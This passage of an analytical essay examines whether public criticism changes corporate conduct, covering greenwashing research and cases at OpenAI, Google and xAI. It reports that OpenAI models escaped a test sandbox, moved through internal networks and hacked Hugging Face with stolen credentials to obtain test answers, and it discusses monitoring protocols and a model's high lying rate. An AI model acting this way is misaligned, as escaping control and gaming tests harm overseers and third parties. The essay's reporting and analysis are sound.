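The July 2026 version uses the matched comparison and finds no statistically significant rise in suppliers' emissions. It leaves out emissions after a product is sold, such as those from the fuel an oil company's customers burn, because these data are missing for many companies. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that companies pushed emissions onto their suppliers, but it doesn't show what happened across the whole supply chain.

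Even the evidence on suppliers is uncertain. A typical company in the sample caused about 23 tonnes of direct emissions per million dollars of revenue, 13 tonnes through purchased energy and 101 tonnes through suppliers. At those levels, the estimated cuts would save about 3.3 tonnes, and the estimated 1.9% rise at suppliers would add back about 1.9 tonnes. The margin of error on that rise runs from slightly below zero to more than 4 tonnes, so the data are consistent with both no shifting and enough shifting to cancel the whole saving. The net saving would be larger for companies with high direct emissions.

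The fall in direct emissions, by contrast, has appeared in every version, though its size has varied. INSEAD Knowledge reported a fall of 5 to 7 percentage points in an earlier version. Because the finding has held up through several changes of method, it deserves more trust than one that appeared only once. The researchers have also become more careful about causation. In 2025 they wrote that campaigns "have real effects", while admitting that they had no natural experiment to prove it. In 2026 they wrote that campaigns "are associated with real changes".

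### Better conduct or better paperwork?

For other subjects, most of the measured improvements were in what companies published. After allegations about waste, companies became 3.3 percentage points more likely to report a waste reduction initiative. After allegations about biodiversity, they became 8 points more likely to report on their impact or their efforts to reduce it. Companies accused of misleading prices became 4.9 points more likely to have a policy of competing fairly. Health and safety policies showed no clear change after allegations about consumer health.

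A company can publish a policy without following it, so some of these improvements could be new examples of the problem the campaigners were complaining about. The only measure of physical conduct was the amount of hazardous waste, and Brendel and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction. Their best estimate was a fall of about a fifth, but the test included only 27 accused companies, too few to show whether campaigns reduce hazardous waste.

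Another weakness of the waste-reporting result is that companies in that sample already reported such initiatives in about 97% of company-years, which left little room for improvement. Data on whether the initiatives worked would be more useful.

### How investors turn criticism into pressure

Because shareholders can vote against a company's managers, Brendel and colleagues tested whether accused companies cut emissions more when they had more climate-conscious investors. They counted investors as climate-conscious if their home country had a stewardship code, which sets out how institutions such as pension funds should oversee the companies they invest in.

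Direct emission intensity fell by 10% more at companies with many such investors than at matched companies. At companies with few, it fell by 6.2% more than at matched companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the reductions are concentrated in the first group and that investors may have used the allegations to press for change.

The two groups' results differ by only about 4 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error at more than 17 points either way. The measure also depends on where investors are based, not on what they believe or what they said to the company. It is plausible that investors helped, but this comparison is only weak evidence that they did.

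Shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting, offer more direct evidence. After an allegation of either kind, environmental proposals rose by 6.8% and social ones by 7.2% relative to matched companies. (The 6.8% comes from the paper's table; its introduction gives 6.2%.) The percentages are changes in one plus the number of proposals, a common way to handle companies that receive none. For companies starting from zero, the environmental increase is roughly one extra proposal a year for every 14 accused companies.

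After Foodwatch criticised Coca-Cola's marketing of sugary drinks, investors filed a proposal for an independent study of the financial and reputational risks of sugar. Most environmental and social proposals fail, so proposals alone probably don't force companies to change. But managers learn even from a losing proposal that the criticism has reached shareholders. Investors may also get more from private conversations that no database records.

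Investors could also sell their shares. In 2025, Brendel and colleagues suggested that some climate-conscious investors had done so, based on larger share price falls at companies where those investors held more of the stock. In 2026 the researchers used a better test, examining the shareholdings directly, and found no sign that these investors were leaving. This suggests that they mostly stayed, which lets them keep voting shares that selling may pass to somebody who cares less about the climate.

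In *The Role of Non-Governmental Organisations in Corporate Governance*, Selmani Herab (2025) found that NGO campaigns were associated with more shareholder resolutions, more votes against management's proposals and more forced departures of chief executives. The campaigns may not have caused these outcomes, since a badly run company may attract both campaigners and angry shareholders.

Timing may also matter. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2024), in *NGO Activism*, studied 2,500 campaigns against American companies. Campaigns timed to coincide with the annual meeting gained a lot of visibility but had little immediate influence. Those launched before the meeting made shareholder proposals more likely to succeed and improved companies' environmental and social performance. Part of the difference may come from who was campaigning, since the researchers argue that young NGOs seek publicity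 first and influence once they have built up credibility. But starting early also gives investors time to read an accusation, question the company about it and decide how to vote.

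## Has public criticism changed what AI companies do?

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and critics have made too few accusations against them to support a study like Brendel and colleagues', which covered 1,211 campaign allegations. The evidence comes from individual cases. In five of them, between 2024 and 2026, outsiders can trace the company's original claim, the accusation and what the company did next. Companies rewrote contracts and published missing documents within days or weeks, but there is much less evidence that criticism changed how they trained or released models.

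These cases probably make criticism look more effective than it is, because they are the ones that became known. Suppose critics make 100 accusations and 10 of them work. If reporters follow up every success but only one failure in ten, the public hears about 10 successes and 9 failures, so more than half of the accusations it hears about worked.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, OpenAI's leaders presented the company as a source of public warnings about AI. In a joint statement posted by co-founder Greg Brockman and quoted by CNBC, Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had "raised awareness of the risks and opportunities" of artificial general intelligence so that the world could prepare for it.

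The day before, 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox that a contract barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Willison (2024), a blogger on software, preserved the key passage. Piper had seen the agreement, and even admitting that it existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it after signing, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

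Piper had the document itself, which is about the best evidence a critic can get. The agreement could silence the people best placed to check OpenAI's claims about safety, though it was not a simple case of ethical washing, since the company had apparently never promised that former staff could speak freely.

Altman soon apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox then published a second article based on leaked documents. According to Gizmodo, the documents showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity. That casts doubt on his claim that he hadn't known, although a chief executive can sign a document without reading it closely.

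On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and release former employees from it, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. This exception means that a mutual agreement can still keep an important witness quiet.

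OpenAI might have changed the agreements anyway. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo quoted by Windows Central that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. The company was also under other pressure that week. The two leaders of its team on long-term risks had just left, one complaining publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused the company of copying her voice. But OpenAI had known about the clause for a month without telling the people it bound, and it told them within a week of Piper's article. Her reporting almost certainly sped up the change, whether or not it was the original cause.

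The criticism may have changed Anthropic's contracts too. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, though it had not tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 one of its co-founders said the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic began before anyone had publicly accused it.

But the co-founder said this only after a critic had accused Anthropic of hiding such agreements. Nanda, a former employee, then confirmed that he had accepted a cash payment and signed one when he left in 2022. Once the public discussion had started, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it did. So the criticism of OpenAI may have been enough to change Anthropic's paperwork for employees who left later, but the public learned of the change, and Nanda was released, only after Anthropic itself was accused.

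### Google's late safety documentation

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, follow them and be open about how they did so. On 25 March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a model card. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and reports its safety test results. Journalists and AI policy researchers pointed out the omission within days, and anyone could check that the model was available without the card.

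Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and fuller results later that month. Critics complained that the first version included too little information about dangerous capabilities.

The best-known protest came afterwards, at the end of August 2025. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The documents had already been online for four months, so the letter can't have caused Google to publish them, though it may have made the company more careful about later models.

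The earlier press criticism may have had some effect. Google had always intended to publish a card, but it did so about two months before declaring the model generally available, sooner than it had promised. The document may have been nearly ready anyway, and nobody outside Google knows how far the schedule moved.

A later release gives some idea of whether Google's habits changed. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute between Google and the Midas Project, the watchdog group she was writing for, which tracks AI companies' safety policies. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance".

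When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

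If she is right, the delay had shrunk from 22 days to seven, but Google was still releasing models before documenting them. It would also have given a misleading answer to a direct question, which is worse than being late. Her inference is plausible but unproven, because a company can get a much higher score from an old model by letting it reason for longer.

### xAI's missing safety report

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also made the Seoul promise. Its first safety framework, published in February 2025, was a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, without a safety report.

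Researchers at rival companies then criticised xAI by name, which is unusual. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that xAI had published no documentation of its testing, though he conceded that other companies' practices, including Anthropic's, had problems too. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. That may have been true, but outsiders could not assess the tests without published results.

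Barak and Marks knew what a safety report normally contains and could see that xAI hadn't published one. They also worked for its competitors, as Barak acknowledged. xAI's supporters could therefore dismiss their complaint as rivalry, but that would be a poor answer because anyone could check the charge by looking for the report.

About five weeks later, in August 2025, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a complete safety framework. The criticism may have contributed, but xAI had other reasons to publish. Gallagher says the framework was already six months overdue. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*, reports that EU rules requiring developers of frontier models to adopt such a policy took effect the same month. That legal duty could explain the framework's timing at least as well as a few posts by rivals.

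In the framework, xAI set an unusually clear limit by saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe when pressured to. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified this by saying the limit didn't apply because it had built the model for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control may be a greater danger with a coding model, because people let such models act on their own.

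A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied in 49% of tests, just under the limit. xAI may have worked to lower the rate, but it is still not reassuring, and a limit that allows it is very lenient.

Critics had therefore got the document they wanted, and although it had not stopped the next release, it made the next accusation easier. In July 2025 they could complain only that xAI had published too little, but by September they could compare a number in its framework with a number in its test results.

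### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was much more detailed than xAI's framework, and a dispute over one row of it shows how much can depend on wording. Under the framework, OpenAI tests each new model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability thresholds, "High" and the more dangerous "Critical", and each requires certain safeguards.

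A table in the framework lists the risks of a model with High cybersecurity capability alongside the required safeguards. The first risk is that attackers could automate and scale up their operations. The second is that a model might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. The description of the second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

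In the safeguards column, OpenAI committed to protections against misalignment (the model itself pursuing goals its developers don't want) before "large-scale internal deployment". That line does not mention autonomy.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In a note near the end of the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, because it could be read as requiring the misalignment safeguards for every model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

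The Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. It said the release also broke SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on 10 February, five days after the release. Fortune changed the headline later that day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the accusation.

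OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that tests used as rough proxies for autonomy had not shown the capability, and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that if the rules really were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

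The wording favours the critics. The safeguards column contains other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy. There is some support for OpenAI's interpretation, though. Only the second risk involves a model escaping control, and it is natural to read the misalignment safeguards as the answer to that risk. The framework also calls the entries in that column "guidelines" and tells staff to choose safeguards by working out how harm could plausibly happen. A reader could reach OpenAI's interpretation in good faith, but few would reach it without having it explained to them.

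The framework also allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe because it lacks "autonomous capability". OpenAI could therefore have accepted the critics' reading and submitted a formal report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. The practical question was whether the company had to prove this or could assume it.

Proving it would have been hard. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and conceded that this wasn't enough for a formal safeguards report on internal use. The other evidence was mixed. The model failed every challenge in one outside laboratory's test of multi-stage cyberattacks. But OpenAI wrote that its own hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of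 hours.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Applying the same rule to autonomy would have required the safeguards. A company has a strong incentive to be less cautious when caution would delay a product. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, told Gallagher that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to it.

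OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the note, because the Midas Project's case would have been much harder to make without it. But unlike Anthropic's policy change later that month, the note came too late to count as an open revision. The disputed safeguards were for internal use, and OpenAI's staff were already using the model when the company explained its interpretation on the day of the release.

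The accusation did not stop or delay anything. OpenAI kept the model on sale and had already said that it would make the wording clearer in future versions of the framework. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law. The document covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. The new laws are enough to explain the document, so it is weak evidence that the Midas Project had any influence.

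No authority settled the question in the following months. California's attorney general, whose office enforces SB 53, would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating. The state later acted over a more serious matter.

### The Hugging Face breach and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI says two of its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown software flaw and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they found one with internet access. They had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, and they got in partly with stolen credentials.

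Critics immediately asked whether the models had reached the framework's Critical threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards such a model needs.

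Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought so on a plain reading but admitted there was room for dispute. The models had not necessarily shown that they could exploit flaws of every severity, including those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The second route is also hard to judge. The models did devise an attack from a general goal, but using stolen credentials is an old technique, and people can disagree about whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

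Johnston also returned to OpenAI's argument from February that it didn't need misalignment safeguards because its model lacked long-range autonomy. The models that hacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked. This shows that the excuse no longer held within six months, and that a company relying on it needed a good way to tell when that happened. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older and weaker model.

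OpenAI's response this time was much more substantial. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, another unreleased model, and that it was slowing Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

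OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all such training, and to all evaluations in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The system is now meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

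This addresses much of what critics had found missing in February. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring of internal use could detect problems only after they had happened and did not cover every training run. Adopting the safeguards earlier might not have prevented the breach, though, because they were for large-scale internal use and the models escaped during a test.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it began the rewrite only when it suspected that a model had already reached that level.

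### Was it the criticism or the breach?

OpenAI's explanations differ slightly. In its August statement, it said that the Hugging Face breach and the results of its tests on Astra had made the work more urgent. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It did not credit its critics. This is weak evidence either way, because few companies like to say that an accident or an opponent forced them to act.

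The order of events suggests that criticism alone was not enough. In February critics accused OpenAI of neglecting misalignment safeguards, and it kept selling the model. In July some of the same people made a similar complaint after a breach, and within a month OpenAI had paused some of its training. The comparison is imperfect because the models were more capable by then and the tests on Astra had added a second worry. OpenAI also took its first steps immediately after the breach, when it stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers.

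A company whose software had just broken into another firm would have had to tighten its security even without public criticism. It faced angry victims, possible lawsuits and the chance that the models would do it again. The breach and the Astra results were therefore probably the main causes of the change.

Criticism may still have affected what OpenAI did about them. By the time it announced the Astra results, critics had spent two weeks telling journalists what its framework required of a model at the Critical level, which would have made it awkward for OpenAI to find that a model had reached that level and carry on as usual. Altman himself appealed to past promises. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Forlini also noticed that OpenAI's talk of "pacing" its development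 echoed a public letter that leading safety experts had signed after the breach. Delaying a major training run is a more substantial response than adopting a critic's wording.

The framework probably mattered too. OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do if a model became this dangerous, and it did part of that when its tests suggested one had. It slowed down and paused some work on Astra, but continued training and evaluations that met the new security rules. A published promise can therefore influence a decision about training, at least when the company's own tests trigger it. Outsiders can't tell how much of that influence came from fear of public criticism and how much from managers' belief in the policy.

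Government pressure was growing at the same time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the breach in August. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, and in his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleged that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

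The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) traces the suit to the Hugging Face breach. The suit is not an official finding that OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It also came three months after the changes announced in August, so it can't have caused them, although fear of a lawsuit might have.

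### Why documents change faster than decisions

| Accusation | What the company did next | Time taken | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI silenced former staff (May 2024) | Dropped the clause and released most people from it | 6 days | OpenAI had noticed the problem a month before; anger among staff |
| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (March 2025) | Published a short card, then a fuller one | 22 days after release | Google had already planned to publish |
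| xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (July 2025) | Published a report and a complete framework | About 5 weeks | Overdue promise; new EU rules |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards (February 2026) | Defended its reading; kept the model on sale | No change to the release | None needed |
| OpenAI's models may have reached the Critical level (July 2026) | Paused some training, added monitoring and began rewriting its framework | About 4 weeks | The breach itself; test results on Astra |

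The quickest change was also one of the easiest. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, so it lost little by giving up the power to do so, except some control over what former staff might say. A few lawyers could make the change in a week. A model card takes longer, but the company has usually done much of the testing already. Postponing a release or a training run can let a competitor get ahead, so managers will resist it unless carrying on is likely to lead to something worse.

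The type of evidence also matters. Piper could show readers a clause that OpenAI could not defend, and the critics of Google and xAI could point to a missing document. But the Midas Project had to argue about what a table meant and about a capability that nobody could measure well. OpenAI could offer a reading that sounded reasonable to people who hadn't studied the framework, and no independent body had the job of deciding who was right before the model went on sale.

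Part of the difference may come from what outsiders can see. They can see when a company publishes a document, but they may never learn that managers delayed a model because they expected criticism. Critics may therefore have influenced development more than these cases suggest. So far, though, there is only one clear example of an AI company giving up a lot to change its plans in response to one of these disputes, and it came after a break-in by the company's own models.

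## When does calling out a firm make things worse?

A company accused of ethical washing can make its claims true, but making fewer claims is often cheaper. If it stops talking about its good work, outsiders lose useful information. The companies that publish most can also receive the most criticism, and criticism can discourage promises that might have done some good and make people distrust honest work. Each of these effects has some evidence behind it, though most of it concerns environmental claims, and several of the studies show less than people say they do.

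### Do critics frighten companies into silence?

In *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing*, Khan, Acuti and colleagues (2025) compared the sustainability ratings of 300 British hotels with what the hotels published online. They found widespread greenhushing, especially among the less sustainable hotels. Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan report in *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* that 62% of the hotels' websites had no information about sustainability, and only 2% of social media posts mentioned it. The researchers also interviewed 16 marketers, who feared accusations of greenwashing, doubted that their green practices worked, and preferred to rely on third-party certificates.

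The interviews support the idea that critics frighten companies, but the counts of hotel posts don't. A hotel that has done little for the environment has little to say about it, so silence among the less sustainable hotels may be honest. Hotels mostly post about rooms and food, and nobody knows what share of their posts would normally be about things like solar panels. The marketers interviewed came from food and wellness companies as well as accommodation, so their fears may not explain why the 300 hotels were quiet.

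*Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) provides better evidence, using 18 years of data on companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognises the top 10% of firms in a range of industries. When these companies faced boycotts, protests or other threats to their reputation, they became less likely to publicise their place in the index. The chip maker AMD stopped mentioning it after critics attacked the environmental effects of its new campus in Texas. As Wendling (2025) recounts in *'Greenhushing'*, AMD began mentioning the index again once the controversy had passed and it had made further environmental pledges.

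The companies stopped advertising a rating, which doesn't mean they did less for the environment. Carlos went beyond this finding in warning activists that by monitoring companies they might "stifle the very practices they intend to encourage". An early version of Brendel and colleagues' study found that accused companies disclosed less, but later versions left that result out.

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* offers an explanation for why good companies might go quiet before bad ones. In this 2026 paper's model, outsiders can't see whether a company is well run, and they are more likely to examine a company that publicises its work. Even a well-run company sometimes fails the examination, perhaps because one of its suppliers has misbehaved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of well-run companies pass and only 40% of badly run ones do. If outsiders start out thinking that a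 company has a 30% chance of being well run, a pass raises that to 46.2% and a fail lowers it to 12.5%. A well-run company can therefore expect to gain about 9 points:

0.8 × 46.2 + 0.2 × 12.5 − 30 = 9.5

If outsiders start at 90%, a pass raises their estimate only to 94.7%, while a fail lowers it to 75%:

0.8 × 94.7 + 0.2 × 75 − 90 = 0.8

The expected gain is now less than one point, so publicity is hardly worth paying for. Data on 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022 fit the model. Companies reported more as they did more, up to a point beyond which they reported less. Those with strong reputations reached that point sooner. However, the data can't show whether managers were afraid, or of what.

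Scrutiny can also improve what companies publish. Research described on an LSE blog (2016) suggests that pressure from civil society helps stop companies from publishing trivial environmental figures while leaving out important ones.

### Critics, courts and politicians

A widely quoted figure for greenhushing comes from a survey of 400 executives at American companies with revenue above $1 billion. According to EcoVadis' *87% of U.S. Companies Quietly Boost Sustainability Spending* (2025), 31% said their company was investing more in sustainability but communicating less about it. Another 8% said it had stopped talking about its commitments in public but was continuing the work, which brings the total to 39%. EcoVadis, which sells sustainability ratings, did not report why these companies were saying less.

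In 2025 American companies had good reasons to keep quiet about sustainability that had nothing to do with campaigners. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) reports that an employee of a company with a large fleet of electric vehicles refused to discuss the fleet with its reporter, saying that President Trump hated such vehicles and "we don't want a target on our backs". Florida's attorney general had subpoenaed two nonprofits that work with companies on climate targets and disclosure, accusing them of belonging to a "climate cartel". ESG Dive (2025) reported a survey of 125 large companies in which 80% had changed their sustainability strategies since January in response to policy changes.

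Lawsuits are harder to separate from criticism, because critics bring some of them. A German court ruled that advertisements calling the Apple Watch "CO2 neutral" were misleading, and the meat companies Tyson and JBS settled complaints by toning down or dropping "net zero" claims. Trellis attributes such cases to environmental groups and class action lawyers. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore fear the same people who would otherwise have criticised it in the press.

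Politics can't explain all of the silence, since it began before Trump's return to office. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole found that a quarter of the companies it surveyed had set science-based emissions targets but did not plan to talk about them. The NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, replied that nobody had verified the companies' answers and that greenhushing had no agreed definition. It had reviewed more than 70 corporate climate strategies since 2022 and found companies such as Nestlé and Nike backing away from carbon-neutrality claims that depended on offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. It found no retreat from well-supported claims. Danone dropped a carbon-neutrality claim of this kind for Evian water and pledged to cut methane from fresh milk by 30% by 2030.

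If going quiet means dropping bad claims, the critics have succeeded. Some claims were certainly worth dropping. In the EcoVadis survey, a third of executives admitted that they had knowingly reported sustainability data based on estimates, even if they knew it was not accurate. But NewClimate studied mostly major companies and wrote before the 2025 surveys, so its reply doesn't show what smaller firms do. An expert quoted by the World Economic Forum (2022) thought companies were unlikely to go quiet worldwide, because about 160 large companies cause 80% of emissions and all are under heavy scrutiny. He worried more about smaller firms, where the habit of reporting is weaker.

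The same survey can suggest that companies have gone quiet or that little has changed. Trellis reported that 85% of 75 firms had maintained or expanded their sustainability programmes while only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them, and called this greenhushing. Wendling, apparently describing the same research, reported that only 13% had scaled back their efforts or their public messages. A company that doesn't repeat a commitment hasn't necessarily hidden it. To find out which reading is right, researchers would have to check which claims companies dropped and whether those claims were true.

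### When candour costs more than silence

Companies that talk about their ethics attract more criticism than companies that don't. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for the best greenwash. Exxon, among the loudest corporate sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention from activists, according to *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011). BP was not very candid, since its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign left out most of its business, but candid people can also attract more criticism by talking about their ethics.

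Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research organisation Epoch, wrote publicly that he was not greatly concerned about violent takeover by AI and that he favoured faster AI development, partly for the sake of his family and friends. A critic on a forum for AI safety researchers cited this as a reason to distrust the field, along with complaints about OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic felt bad about picking on Epoch, which was "unusually forthcoming", and guessed that for every organisation like it, at least three others only pretended to care about extinction risks. Because the critic did not name any of those others, the long argument that followed was about what Sevilla really believed, and they avoided similar scrutiny.

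One commenter then looked up the rest of Sevilla's thread, in which Sevilla put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humans at 15% and said he was worried about concentration of power. The shorter quotations had made him look less concerned than he was. The criticism was still legitimate, because some people had wrongly assumed that Epoch existed to reduce extinction risks and had reason to want to know that it didn't. But an organisation watching the exchange might well have decided to publish less about its motives.

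Lyon and Maxwell's model shows how this affects what companies disclose. Suppose that a company has two projects, and that a success adds 10 points to its reputation while a failure adds nothing. If the company says nothing about a project, outsiders don't know whether it is hiding a failure or never measured the result. The points they give it for an unreported project are

10 × (1 − θ)*r* / (1 − θ*r*)

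where *r* is the chance that one of its projects succeeds and θ is the chance that it knows the result. If θ is 0.5, a well-regarded company (*r* = 0.9) gets 8.2 points for each unreported project, and a poorly regarded one (*r* = 0.2) gets 1.1.

Now suppose each company knows that one of its projects succeeded and the other failed. Critics punish any company they catch reporting only the success, and that company loses 3 points on average.

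| What the company reports | Well-regarded company | Poorly regarded company |
|---|---|---|
| Only the success, without critics | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| Only the success, with critics | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| Nothing | 16.4 | 2.2 |
| Both results | 10 | 10 |

Without critics, both companies do best by reporting only the success. With critics, the poorly regarded company does best by reporting both results, and the well-regarded one by saying nothing. The example keeps outsiders' beliefs fixed. In Lyon and Maxwell's full model, where those beliefs adjust to what companies do, activist pressure likewise makes poor performers disclose more but can stop good performers from disclosing at all.

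Outsiders can change this by assuming the worst about anything a company leaves out. The company then gains nothing by staying silent, and reporting both results is the best choice for everyone. The assumption is fair when outsiders know the company has the result, for example because it has said it runs a particular safety test, but it is unfair to a small firm that can't afford to measure anything. More than a quarter of consumers in one survey already assumed that companies that don't report on their sustainability goals aren't doing anything, according to Sustainability Online's *Trust in corporate sustainability ‘on a downward slope’, study claims*.

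A company can also protect itself by making its promises vague. xAI's limit on how often its models could lie, for example, was easy to criticise because it was numerical. Suppose a precise promise earns a company 10 points and a vague one earns 4, but critics can prove a breach only if the promise is precise, and the company loses 30 points if they do. If *m* is the chance that the company will miss its goal, the precise promise is worth 10 − 30*m* points on average, so the vague one is better for the company whenever *m* is above 20%. On these assumptions, companies will be vaguest about their hardest goals, which are the ones outsiders most need to understand.

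### Can an unfulfilled promise do some good?

Critics usually treat a gap between a company's words and its conduct as hypocrisy. Three organisation scholars, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that the gap can be useful. Aspirational talk is their term for an organisation's descriptions of itself that its current practices can't yet live up to. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.)

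In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), Christensen and colleagues describe how talk can lead to action. Managers first discuss ideas freely, then agree on a goal worded vaguely enough that few people object. Once someone with authority announces the goal publicly, employees, journalists and campaigners can demand that the company act on it. Managers may then find that they have committed to more than they intended. The paper cites research that called this "moral entrapment" in the case of banks that signed up to the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard of responsibility. In another study, described by Emerald Publishing, an executive called public statements a "commitment device".

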